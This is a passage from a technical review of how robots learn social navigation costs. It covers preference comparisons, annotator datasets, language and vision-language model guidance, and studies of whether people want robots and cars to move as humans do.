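If the answers split evenly, the gap is zero. If 90% favor A, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20. If 95% favor A, it is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. Going from 90% to 95% widens the gap by about a third.

In the corridor example with weights of 1 and 5, the cost of the wide pass is 0.5 lower than that of the direct one, so the model predicts that people choose the wide pass 62% of the time. If 90% actually choose it, the difference in cost has to be 2.20. We could get this difference either by multiplying both weights by 4.4 or by leaving the time weight at 1 and raising the closeness weight to 8.4. These solutions give the robot quite different trade-offs between time and closeness, and we can only tell which is right by asking people about other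 pairs.

The gap in cost between two options reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much they care. Nearly everyone would choose a robot that passes at 1.0 m over one that passes at 0.9 m if nothing else differed, even if they hardly minded either. The model would then assign the two passes very different costs. When all the answers in a dataset agree, the weights can grow without limit, so most methods restrict their size.

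To fit the cost, the software minimises a loss that adds up the following term for every answer:

−log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(C(chosen) − C(rejected)))

An answer that the model considered 90% likely adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it considered 10% likely adds 2.30. If the cost is a weighted sum, a step that reduces the loss changes the weights by

α · (1 − P) · (f(rejected) − f(chosen))

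where P is the probability the model gave to the actual answer. Apart from the factor 1 − P, this is the update for a push, with the pushed path as the chosen one. The extra factor means that an answer the model already expected hardly changes the weights.

### Which questions are worth asking

One comparison provides at most one bit of information, and usually much less. Suppose the robot knows that the time weight is 1 and considers closeness weights of 3 and 5 equally likely. It asks someone to choose between the direct and wide passes. A person with a weight of 5 would choose the wide pass 62% of the time, and a person with a weight of 3 would choose it 38% of the time. The answer "wide" raises the probability of a weight of 5 only from 50% to 62%. On average, the question removes 0.04 bits of the robot's one bit of uncertainty.

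A better question compares a pass at 0.2 m with one at 1.2 m that takes four seconds longer. The cost gap is 1 in one direction or the other, depending on the weight, so the answer changes the probability from 50% to 73% or 27% and removes 0.16 bits of uncertainty. A question is useful when the candidate weights predict different answers with some confidence. Comparing two nearly identical passes would be useless because the answer would be a toss-up whatever the weight was. So would comparing a quick, wide pass with a slow, close one, because the robot can predict the answer almost regardless of the weight.

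The better question may need a wider corridor than the one the robot is in. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, therefore let the software invent the scene as well as the paths. The procedure is:

1. Sample possible weights from the current belief and keep a few that differ strongly.
2. Plan the best path under each of them.
3. Calculate the expected information from every pair of these paths.
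4. Repeat this in other invented scenes, and ask about the best pair found.
5. Update the belief with the answer and start again.

In tests with a simulated delivery robot and a task at a table, this method learned more accurate rewards from the same number of questions than earlier methods, which chose from a fixed set of paths. Participants in a user study reported less mental effort. But the delivery robot's features were path length and types of ground, and nobody had to judge how it passed a person. People may also find it harder to judge an imagined encounter with a robot than an imagined patch of grass.

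Basu, in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, also asks people why they prefer one path, so each question yields more information. If someone says they chose based on distance, the software can raise the closeness weight and leave the time weight alone. In Basu's simulations and user studies, the software learned driving preferences more accurately from these richer questions than from comparisons alone. The same follow-up question could prevent some of the unintended learning from pushes.

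### Thousands of answers from onlookers

Training a neural network to represent a cost takes thousands of answers, compared with the few needed for a cost with two weights. *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward network on 5,000 preferences from more than ten human supervisors. The supervisors compared short segments of a robot's runs among simulated pedestrians and could call a pair equal. The network assigned a reward to each moment, and the comparison model predicted the supervisors' answers from each segment's total reward. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

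Eight people rated a real robot's comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5 in a test. Wang and colleagues added the two ratings and multiplied the sum by ten, giving a score from 20 to 100. NaviSTAR, which learns its reward from preferences, scored 93, while a version with the same kind of network for interpreting the crowd but a hand-written reward scored 86. With an older network, learning from preferences scored 89 and a hand-written reward 80. Preferences scored higher with both networks, but by less than half a point on each five-point question, and the versions also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. With only eight participants, this is weak evidence that the preferences themselves made the robot more comfortable to be around.

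The supervisors also see the robot and the people from above, as circles on a plane in the simulator. They can tell whether one circle cuts in front of another, but not how it feels when a machine comes up from behind.

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) asked annotators five yes-or-no questions about images from a robot's camera: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving badly. The images came from drives in which a person steered the robot around a campus, and from shorter drives that the researchers had cut off before a collision or other unsafe behaviour. There were about 140,000 images, but annotators could skip ahead with the same answers until something relevant changed.

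The software turns these answers into a ranking of 25 actions, which combine five speeds with five turning rates. It starts from the action the human driver took, or from a slower, sharply turning one if the annotator reported danger. Other actions score lower the further they are from that starting action. The annotator's answers determine how quickly the score drops in each direction, so that at least 95% of the probability goes to a direction the annotator favours.

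A model called Plackett–Luce then extends the comparison model to rankings. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, where someone picks the best of 25 actions, then the best of the remaining 24, and so on. The probability of the ranking is

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(R(aⱼ)) / (exp(R(aⱼ)) + exp(R(aⱼ₊₁)) + … + exp(R(a₂₅)))

where the product runs over the places j and R(aⱼ) is the reward of the action in place j. With only two actions, this is the comparison model again. Training makes the rankings as probable as possible, without asking about each of the 300 pairs of actions.

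The ranking contains much more detail than the annotators provided. Five yes-or-no answers carry at most five bits, but ranking 24 actions below a fixed top choice takes 79 bits. The remaining detail comes from the driver's action and the assumption that actions close to it are better. Four of the five questions are also about what the robot can do, so an annotator could truthfully answer that it can speed up even when a pedestrian would prefer that it didn't.

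On a real robot, a policy trained with the HALO reward reached its goal in 80%, 90% and 80% of runs at three locations, with ten runs at each. A policy trained the same way with a hand-written reward reached it in 50%, 10% and 0% of runs, even though that reward used a laser scanner. The researchers measured how far the robot strayed from a human driver's path, and didn't ask the pedestrians for their opinion. This measure treats leaving people more room than the driver did as an error. At the second location, a planner with the HALO reward made a wide detour around pedestrians and strayed 1.57 m from the driver's path, compared with 0.68 m for the same kind of planner without it, although failed runs also contributed to the 1.57 m figure.

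*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) went back to comparisons for a later dataset. Eight annotators saw paths drawn onto camera images and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Each image had four candidates: the path the robot had actually driven, two rotated copies and one on the side that an annotator favoured. This produced more than 1.1 million comparisons, or about 140,000 per annotator, which would take each person almost 80 hours at two seconds per answer.

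The annotators could reject the human driver's recorded path because it was only one of the candidates. Policies trained on the paths they preferred had about half as many near-collisions on held-out images as policies trained on the recorded paths. The learned reward matched 88% of the held-out comparisons.

Two annotators looking at the same image agreed 79% of the time. The formula for the cost gap needs the share of answers that favour one path, so it can't use this figure directly. If 90% of answers favour one path, two randomly chosen annotators agree only 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Annotators could also answer that both paths were bad or that they had no preference, but Seneviratne and colleagues left those answers out when training the reward.

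### Preferences that no person expressed

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison model, but a program labels the comparisons instead of a person. The program compares two segments of simulated driving by written criteria. If only one segment contains a collision, the other gets a preference of 0.9. Otherwise, the segment that made more progress towards the goal gets about 0.7. The program adjusts this figure slightly according to how often the robot entered an unsafe zone around a pedestrian.

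A label of 0.9 trains the reward network toward a gap of ln 9, the same gap it would learn if nine in ten people had chosen that segment. But the researchers chose both the number and the order of priorities. The adjustment for entering unsafe zones is at most 0.08, so it can lower the preference for the faster segment from 0.70 to 0.62 but never reverse it. If neither segment contains a collision, the program therefore scores a robot that crowds people the whole way above one that keeps its distance and makes slightly less progress, though many pedestrians would probably choose differently.

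Chen and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that human labels are costly and biased by annotators' subjectivity. In 500 simulated tests, their reward produced a higher success rate than one learned from human labels with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms (94.6% compared with 93.2%, 95.4% with 82.6%, and 90.6% with 62.2%). The tests measured collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to what the program's criteria reward. With the third algorithm, where the difference was largest, the robot trained on human labels collided slightly less often (7.0% compared with 7.4%) but ran out of time in 31% of tests. It may have been too hesitant, but the tests could not show whether the people around it would have appreciated the caution.

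The generated labels are useful for teaching a robot to reach its goal without hitting anyone. But they are no better as evidence of social preferences than a hand-written cost, because the network can only learn what the criteria already contain. It is also strange to object that human labels are subjective when the aim is to learn what people find comfortable.

### Judging paths with uncertain outcomes

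The comparison model assumes that each path has one cost, but in a crowd, a manoeuvre that usually goes well occasionally ends in a collision. Most methods assume that people judge such uncertain outcomes by their expected utility, the average of their values weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory holds that people give too much weight to rare events and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

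Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, describe the distortion of probabilities with the function

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With values of γ based on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 1% chance counts like a chance of roughly 6% to 8%, while a 50% chance counts like slightly less than 50%. If someone rejects a path with a 1% risk of collision for this reason, a method that assumes expected utility will set the cost of a collision several times higher than the person would. The inflated cost might do little harm on other paths with a 1% risk, but it would be wrong wherever the probability was different.

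Tung and colleagues tested this with seven robot actions in simulated corridors, doorways and other scenes, running each action 50 times to get a range of outcomes. Some simulated teachers chose by expected utility and others by prospect theory. When the teachers used prospect theory, a learner that allowed for it lost much less value through its choices than one that assumed expected utility. The learner that assumed expected utility did better when the teachers did use it, because the other learner had unnecessary parameters to estimate.

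The study shows that if people judge robots in this way, the wrong model of choice leads to a worse reward. It does not show that people do judge robots this way, because all the teachers were programs. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### What an answer costs and whose view it records

| | Effort | One response provides | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kollmitz and colleagues | Four runs per person | A corrected path, or silence | The person the robot passes |
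| de Heuvel and colleagues | About 20 minutes per person | A whole path with its speeds | The person the robot passes, in virtual reality |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 choices by over ten people | At most one bit, or a tie | Supervisors watching a simulation |
| Seneviratne and colleagues, HALO | Five answers each time a scene changes | At most five bits | Annotators, and the driver whose action they start from |
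| Seneviratne and colleagues, CHOP | 1.1 million choices by eight people | Usually one bit or less | Annotators with the robot's camera view |
| Chen and colleagues | Writing the criteria | Any number of labels | The researchers |

The people whom the robot passes give few responses, but each contains a lot of information. A drawn path specifies the robot's route and its speed at every point, so a few dozen were enough to train de Heuvel and colleagues' controllers. Onlookers can supply far more answers and can judge dangerous situations without anyone getting hurt. But they have to imagine how the encounter feels, and a large network trained on their comparisons may learn image details that are correlated with the better paths but don't make them better. A sensible approach would be to ask onlookers about collisions and obvious rudeness, and the people affected about distance, speed and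 timing.

Even a robot that asks the people affected has to decide how to combine their answers. If 90% of answers favour one path, each person may choose it nine times in ten, or nine in ten people may always choose it while the tenth always chooses the other. The comparison model infers a gap of ln 9 in both cases, but in the second case this understates how consistent the nine are and reverses the tenth person's preference. With users like A and B in equal numbers, a pooled model would score the curve and the wall as equally good, although neither user thinks so.

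*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes grouping people with similar preferences and learning a reward for each group, as a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. Grouping also lets the answers of similar people make up for noise in any one person's. A household robot could find out its owner's group by asking a few questions, but a delivery robot has only a few seconds with each bystander and would have to guess the group from how they look or move, or treat everyone alike.

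## Can words and vision-language models supply the social cost?

Someone who pushes a robot aside or picks one of two paths shows what they prefer but not why. The sentence "you're blocking the queue" gives the reason, and a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, can connect it to other situations. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so it can judge a scene without anyone saying anything. Spoken explanations and vision-language models both reduce people's effort, but an explanation expresses what the speaker wants, while a model's judgement comes from its training data and the engineers' instructions.

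### From a sentence to four weights

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, let a user tell the robot how to drive. The software works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the camera image: the type of room, the lighting, the objects and their rough distances, and whether anyone is present.
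2. A language model combines this description with the user's sentence to write a rule, such as keeping far from people in the kitchen, and stores it in a list.
3. A second language model picks the rules that fit the current scene and outputs four weights between 0 and 1, for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed.
4. A driving policy takes these weights as input. Reinforcement learning has already trained it to drive under different weights, so it needs no retraining when they change.

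The user can read and edit the rules, which is a clear advantage over weights hidden in a network. But a new request replaces any stored rule it contradicts. If one person in a household asks for more room and another then asks the robot to come closer, the software keeps only the second request.

The researchers tested the translation into weights on 27 indoor scenes for which they had written the correct weights themselves. The average error was 0.10 with the best language model and 0.44 with the worst. For distance from people, the errors of these two models were 0.04 and 0.81. An error of 0.81 could turn a request for plenty of room into nearly the opposite.

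Twenty-four people also stated their preferences for pictured rooms and rated the rules generated from them. The rules from two language models scored 6.35 and 6.08 on a seven-point scale for ease of interpretation. But no robot drove with the resulting weights in this study, so the participants judged only the wording.

In separate tests on a real robot, the researchers gave the instructions themselves. When they told it to stay as far from people as possible, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in a supermarket, over five runs each. The weights also had side effects. Asking for a short route in the kitchen cut the path from 3.26 to 2.96 m, but the robot's average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. At those speeds, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14, which probably wouldn't suit someone who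 wants an efficient robot.

Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules 5.9 and producing the weights 3.3. Even when the rules don't need updating, the weights lag about 13 seconds behind the scene, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 18 m. The policy keeps avoiding collisions in the meantime, but it uses weights for a situation that may be over. That delay is acceptable for a lasting preference about a room, but too long for responding to one person walking past.

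### Words that change the features

All four weights apply to features that the researchers chose, so no sentence can teach this robot to queue. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, addresses this with a method called FLEX, which uses words to choose the features and demonstrations to set the weights.

Suppose a robot in a simulated kitchen considers only its distance to the goal and to the fridge, and a user says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." FLEX makes up to three changes. It adds the distance to the stove as a feature, generalises it to all heat sources, including the kettle, and removes the irrelevant distance to the fridge. A language model names each new feature and writes the code that calculates it. Standard maximum entropy IRL then fits the feature weights to demonstrations.

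The researchers tested seven combinations of these changes on a 9-by-9 grid, where the best possible path scored 1 and the worst scored 0. FLEX scored at least 0.91 on every combination. A method that could only add features dropped to 0.59 when the task was to generalise a feature. Asking the language model for a whole new feature list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

They also tested each operation separately in 105 trials, 15 for each combination. Adding failed in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and removing in 3.8%. No operation had more than nine errors, so no combination failed in all 15 of its trials. The language model must therefore have got the same correction right in some trials and wrong in others.

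Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX above the method that only adds features for task performance, understanding what they meant and leaving other behaviour unchanged. However, the researchers had set the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the path to aim for. The study therefore tested whether people could communicate a preference they were given, but did not test whether the robot learned participants' own preferences.

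A missing feature can go unnoticed. In one of the arm's tasks, a phone lay next to a laptop, and the arm avoided both, although it had a feature only for the laptop. The missing phone feature became apparent when someone took the laptop away.

FLEX has not been tried on social navigation, but in principle it could add the feature that the pharmacy robot lacks. Given "don't push in", the language model could write code that penalises entering the space between the counter and the first person in line. But this code can use only the objects and properties that the robot's perception provides, so another part of the system has to recognise who is queuing. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

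FLEX uses words only to choose features, so if someone said "stay even further away", it would ignore the request for a larger weight. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning* (2024) learns from comparative phrases such as "move faster", and its experiments suggest these work better than choices between two paths. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken explanation, so if a person pushes the robot and says "give me more room", the push could change the closeness weight and not the time weight.

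### A recommendation as a cost term

With Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, the person in front of the robot doesn't have to say anything. When a fast detector finds a person, a gesture or a door, the software sends the camera image and the robot's current motion to GPT-4V, a vision-language model. The answer has to follow a fixed pattern: left, straight or right, plus a change of speed. The software converts it into a recommended speed vₕ and turning rate ωₕ, and adds this term to the planner's cost:

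social cost = w₁|v − vₕ| + w₂|ω − ωₕ|

In an invented example, the robot is driving straight ahead at 0.3 m/s and the recommendation is to slow to 0.2 m/s and turn right at 0.3 radians per second. With both weights at 1, following the recommendation has a cost of 0, continuing straight at the same speed has a cost of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and slowing to 0.2 m/s but turning left at 0.3 radians per second has a cost of 0.6. The term measures how far the robot departs from the recommendation and doesn't include the person's position. Passing the person on the left with plenty of room therefore has a higher social cost than passing closely on the right.

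Some of the advice also comes from the engineers, who instruct the model in the prompt to move right when passing someone, to overtake on the left and not to obstruct people's paths. Song and colleagues suggest changing the first rule in countries where people keep left. Editing the prompt is easier than collecting new demonstrations, but a robot that keeps right is then following a hand-written rule.

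They compared the dynamic window planner with and without this term in four indoor encounters. Seven people took part in each, and each method made 21 runs per encounter. Collisions include cases where someone had to stop the robot, and the ratings are out of 5:

| Encounter | Collisions without | Collisions with | Rating without | Rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 29% | 14% | 3.99 | 4.31 |
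| Head-on, person signals stop | 19% | 0% | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 19% | 5% | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 38% | 10% | 3.59 | 4.04 |

These ratings are valuable because they come from the people the robot encountered. But the study didn't include a planner with a hand-written social cost for comparison, so a detector and a simple rule to keep right might have done as well in the head-on case. The stop signal is better evidence for the model, since only the version with the model responded to it. In the doorway, the plain planner often froze because it could not find a path, which looked much like waiting politely.

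Each answer took two to three seconds, during which a pedestrian walks about 3 to 4 m. The method also did worse when other researchers tried it with several people in view. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it three times in each of four scenes. The robot did well near someone cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, but among people walking and talking, it stopped and rotated in front of a pedestrian. At a queue, it kept turning right until it got stuck. Each recommendation covers only the next movement, so a series of reasonable turns can fail to bring the robot to its goal.

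Fang and colleagues' own system has a vision-language model choose from three to six complete paths drawn on the camera image. The robot stayed out of zones the researchers had marked as off limits, such as the space between a photographer and the person posing. They used these zones so that they could rely less on subjective surveys. The result shows that the robot followed the researchers' idea of etiquette, which the people in the scenes did not help define.

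### Scores on a costmap

Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, keep the vision-language model further away from the steering. Other software detects and tracks the objects around the robot. The model receives three camera images taken a second apart, along with a list of these objects and their estimated distances and speeds. It identifies the ground the robot may drive on and gives each object a score:

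- −1 for a person worth following
- 0 for something irrelevant
- 1 to 5 for something to avoid, with 5 for critical dangers

Each score sets the height of a bell-shaped hill of cost around the object, and the software stretches the hill according to the object's speed. A person the robot should follow gets a dip instead, which attracts the robot. The costmap adds these hills and dips to the costs for obstacles, unsuitable ground and distance from the goal, and the planner looks for a low-cost path through it.

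Two checks guard against errors. In the first, the model compares the tracking data with the images, and the software measures again if a person looks much closer than the listed distance. The second is faster and doesn't use the model. If the laser scanner detects an unlisted object in the strip that the robot will cover in the next 1.5 seconds, the software immediately adds a high cost. Newly detected objects get a score of 3 until the model has assessed them, so the robot never has to wait for an answer.

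Liao and colleagues' method needed no human interventions in six runs along a crowded 150 m campus corridor, while five other methods each needed 2 to 24. It was also the fastest, at 278 seconds on average. The robot spent 6.9 seconds per run within 0.3 m of an obstacle or person, compared with 4.4 seconds for a planner based on the social force model, but that planner needed 16 interventions. Liao and colleagues report no ratings from the people in the corridor.

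They also measured the effect of delay, using 83 recorded drives in which a person steered a robot. With the corridor test's four-second delay, the planned paths kept 82% of the improvement from the model's scores, measured by distance from the driver's path. Most of what the scores capture therefore seems to change slowly. But people in a recording can't react to the new path, so the test may miss some of the harm from late responses. Liao and colleagues also mention that the model sometimes gives every object the same score, which makes the robot too cautious.

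The scores are only partly social, because the prompt is about which objects matter for safe and efficient driving, not what people would mind. Each score also belongs to one object, so the costmap has the same problem with queues as the hand-written costs. Suppose the hill around a standing person is round, with a spread of 1 m. If the robot counts only the nearest person, it would need to give the first person in the pharmacy queue a score 1.7 times the last person's before joining the back had a lower cost than cutting in.

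### Does the model agree with the people present?

On the recorded drives, G2-Nav's paths were 0.55 m from the driver's on average, compared with 1.12 m when every object had a score of 3. The model's scores therefore contain information about how a careful driver moves among people, although the driver was also guessing what those people wanted.

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with human answers to 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 campus scenes. The questions covered where the people in each scene were, how they moved and whether they were responding to the robot. At least five people recruited online answered the questions for each scene. The best model, o4-mini, matched a given person's answer 62% of the time. People matched each other 60% of the time, and simple rules based on tracked positions matched a given person's answer 64% of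 the time.

People disagreed so often that the highest possible score was 74%, achieved by always giving the most common answer. Newer models may come closer to that limit. On the social questions alone, o4-mini scored 66%, the rules 71% and GPT-4o 47%. Fang and colleagues had used GPT-4o's choices to train their smaller model, although choosing a path is a different task from answering these questions. Munje and colleagues asked each model every question once, so their results don't show how often a model would change its answer.

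In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an expert checked a model's descriptions of how people behaved near a robot. When the cue was distance, 14 of 17 responses were right. When it was gaze, two prompting methods each described 65 of 108 clips accurately, but not the same 65. Some clips were also ambiguous, since a person staring at a robot may be welcoming it or may only be curious.

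A robot can recognize people accurately and still move inconsiderately around them. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns images directly into driving actions. The model distinguished people from objects internally, but how far it swerved depended mainly on how strongly something stood out from the background. With a separate cost term, an engineer can at least check whether a person is given more weight than a bin.

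Of these results, the ratings in Song and colleagues' study are the closest to the judgement of the people affected, but they compare whole planners and don't show whether each recommendation was what the person wanted. To check, researchers could ask the model and the person about the same encounter. The two would probably disagree most where preferences are personal. In de Heuvel and colleagues' study, user A wanted the robot in view and user B wanted it along the wall, and a camera image of either user in a corridor would not show that difference.

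## Do people want robots to move as people do?

Cameras can record people as they walk and drive, which takes less of their time than asking them what they want from a robot. According to *Walking with Robots*, research on social navigation has taken much of its inspiration from how humans move. Suppose pedestrians pass each other at 75 cm and a robot learns to do the same. This suits the people it passes only if four conditions hold. The distance pedestrians keep has to reflect what they like, not just what a narrow corridor or a departing train allowed. They have to want the same distance when being passed as when passing, and the same distance from a robot as from a person. They also have to agree well enough for one cost function to suit them all.

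### Driving and being driven

Cars allow a direct test of whether people want others to do what they do themselves, because the same person can drive a route and then ride it as a passenger. Many engineers assume they do. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect in *STAGE* that users of automated cars will want a driving style that closely resembles their own.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. First, each student drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as merging, changing lanes and turning at junctions. In a later session, the student rode as a passenger while the car repeated some of these tasks in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students did not know that one style was their own. To keep them from recognising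 it, the researchers changed the scenery and the task order, and smoothed out wobbles caused by the simulator's sensitive steering.

The students rated each style from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also calculated how defensive each style was from measurements such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns.

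On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test tasks. The preference for more defensive driving was clear when a slow car forced a lane change in front of fast traffic, and when the car stopped at a light and then turned left. But in an easier lane change, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, and several had driven more defensively than even the defensive car. One of them, watching a replay of their own drive, complained that the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

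Yet on each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, although 46% to 67% of the students failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs, but their beliefs about their own style had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they had actually driven.

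Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students rated preference and similarity together, so they may have liked a ride first and then decided that it resembled their driving. Either way, a cost function that perfectly explained their recorded driving would have produced a car that many of them liked less than another in the study. The study doesn't show how their ideal car would drive, because they could choose only among four styles and the simulator didn't let them feel the car move.

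Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a moving simulator in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. Thirty-two people completed the experiment on simulated country roads, in dry weather and rain. They experienced a replay of their own driving, a sporty style, a car that stayed exactly in the middle of its lane, and a passive style that cut corners less and moved over for oncoming traffic. Average comfort ratings were 8.40 for the passive style, 7.92 for the lane-centred one, 7.06 for their own driving and 5.80 for the sporty one. Only 18% clearly recognised their own driving.

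Half the participants had never used a driving simulator, so the replays probably contained some driving that was clumsier than it would have been on a real road. Ratings of the replays also varied much more than ratings of the passive style, which suggests that some people liked their own style. Haselberger and colleagues list four earlier studies in which people preferred their own style and two that found the opposite. The evidence that people generally prefer careful driving is stronger than the evidence that they dislike their own style.

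One remedy is to learn a person's style and then shift it. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a method that makes a car more or less aggressive relative to its user's own driving. It also cites a study in which aggressive drivers preferred defensive cars even more strongly than other drivers did. If this holds generally, adding the same amount of caution for everyone won't work, and the car has to learn from each user's reactions how far to shift its style from theirs.

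The usual tests of such systems would not reveal the problem, because a car that imitates the driver closely scores well even if the driver dislikes the ride. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure how closely a personalised car imitates the driver and don't ask the driver to rate the result.

The difference between how people move and how they want a robot to move should be larger for pedestrians than for passengers, because a passenger arrives sooner when the car drives faster. In the corridor example, a person with a closeness weight of 3 and a time weight of 1 takes the direct pass when walking, since it saves them two seconds. When a robot passes them, the robot saves the two seconds. If they value the robot's time half as much as their own, the direct pass has a cost of 5 + 2.4 = 7.4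 and the wide pass has a cost of 6 + 0.9 = 6.9, so they would want the robot to pass wide even though they would take the direct pass themselves. A recording of their walk doesn't show how much they value the robot's time.

### The distance people keep and the distance they like

In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) had robots drive past people who were standing still. Pepper, a humanoid robot, drove past 20 participants, and a box-shaped industrial robot drove past 21. Each robot moved at 0.35 m/s and passed in front of the person, behind them, or to their left or right, at three distances. After each of the 24 passes, the participant rated their comfort from 1 to 7.

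Comfort rose with distance, and the researchers described the relationship with the curve

comfort = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

where d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person, a sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how much distance it takes to get there. For passes in front by the humanoid, the fitted curve rises from 4.2 at 50 cm to 6.6 at 90 cm. For passes behind, it rises only from 3.5 to 4.8, and it would never exceed 4.9 at any distance. In front of the person, the robot reaches that level at about 59 cm. With the industrial robot, passing behind was also the least comfortable option, but the difference was smaller.

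This conflicts with the common egg-shaped cost, which allows a robot to pass closer behind a person than in front. Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, without knowing where it was going. They also had nothing to do except pay attention to the robot, and the researchers had asked them to keep their shoulders straight. Someone reading a poster might not notice a robot behind them, and might be more startled by one that suddenly appeared in front. Neggers and colleagues also expect people to need more room in front when they are walking, so the egg shape may still be right for walkers.

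*The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), by the same research group, tested 32 people as they walked along a corridor while Pepper came towards them and passed at distances from 50 to 130 cm. The average comfort rating rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm, but beyond about 80 to 90 cm, each additional 10 cm made no significant difference. An average rating of 6 corresponded to 80 cm.

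Pedestrians keep nearly the same distance from each other. Corbetta, Meeusen and colleagues (2018), in *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions*, tracked people in Eindhoven railway station for about six months and picked out 9,089 encounters in which two people walking in opposite directions passed each other with nobody else nearby. Pairs who had been heading straight for each other were on average about 75 cm apart when side by side. In this case, a robot would have learned a distance that people find comfortable from the recordings.

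The match is partly luck, because the researchers chose the rating of 6 arbitrarily. Ratings also depended on the robot's earlier passes. In half the trials, Pepper passed a little wider each time, and in the other half a little closer. The fitted curves reached a rating of 6 at about 69 cm when the passes were getting wider and at about 90 cm when they were getting closer. A single comfortable distance is therefore only a rough summary, even for one robot in one corridor.

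Copying the 75 cm to another robot can also be a mistake, because that distance is measured between centres. Two pedestrians with shoulders 41 cm wide have a 34 cm gap at that distance. Pepper is 48 cm wide, so it leaves about the same gap when it passes a pedestrian at 80 cm. A delivery robot 65 cm wide would leave a 27 cm gap at 80 cm, and would need to pass at about 89 cm to match Pepper. A cost function that uses the gap between bodies as its feature avoids this mistake.

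Other parts of human behaviour transfer less well to robots. The station's pedestrians typically walked at about 1.3 m/s, but Pepper moved at only 0.35 m/s. A second experiment tested an industrial robot at four speeds, and comfort generally fell as the robot went faster, so 80 cm may be too close for a robot that moves at walking pace. People were also less comfortable when the robot overtook them than when it came towards them (4.55 compared with 5.51). A robot that learned from pedestrians would overtake people too, because pedestrians often overtake each other.

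People leave more room when they can set the distance themselves. The participants who drew robot paths in virtual reality kept the robot at least 1.1 m away on average, which is also where comfort peaked in the corridor experiment. Two pedestrians who pass at 75 cm may have decided that more room was not worth a longer detour. IRL can represent this trade-off if the cost includes the detour, but it will still learn how much a detour bothers pedestrians, who get tired and so have more reason than a robot to avoid one.

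### Moving over early

People may also want a robot to react sooner than a pedestrian would. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings with 42 company employees in a mock-up hallway. In the new behaviour, the robot drove down the middle and moved to the left side when it detected an oncoming person 8 m away. In the three alternatives, it drove along the left side from the start and either kept a steady speed, slowed down within 1.2 m of the person, or stopped within that distance.

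In head-on meetings, participants rated the robot's early lane change as safer and smoother than continuing, slowing down or stopping. They also rated it as more polite than continuing or slowing down, but not significantly more polite than stopping. The lane change didn't help them walk faster. At a blind corner, where the robot could not see people from far away, no behaviour was clearly preferable.

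People preferred a robot that had to get out of their way to one that was already at the side. Some of the ten people in a pilot study worried that a robot already at the side might suddenly change position. In interviews after the main experiment, some participants said they felt secure when they could tell that the robot had noticed them and was responding. However, the robot also drove closer to the wall after the early lane change, which gave people 20 cm more room than in the other conditions. The main experiment therefore can't show how much of the preference came from seeing the robot respond and how much from the extra room.

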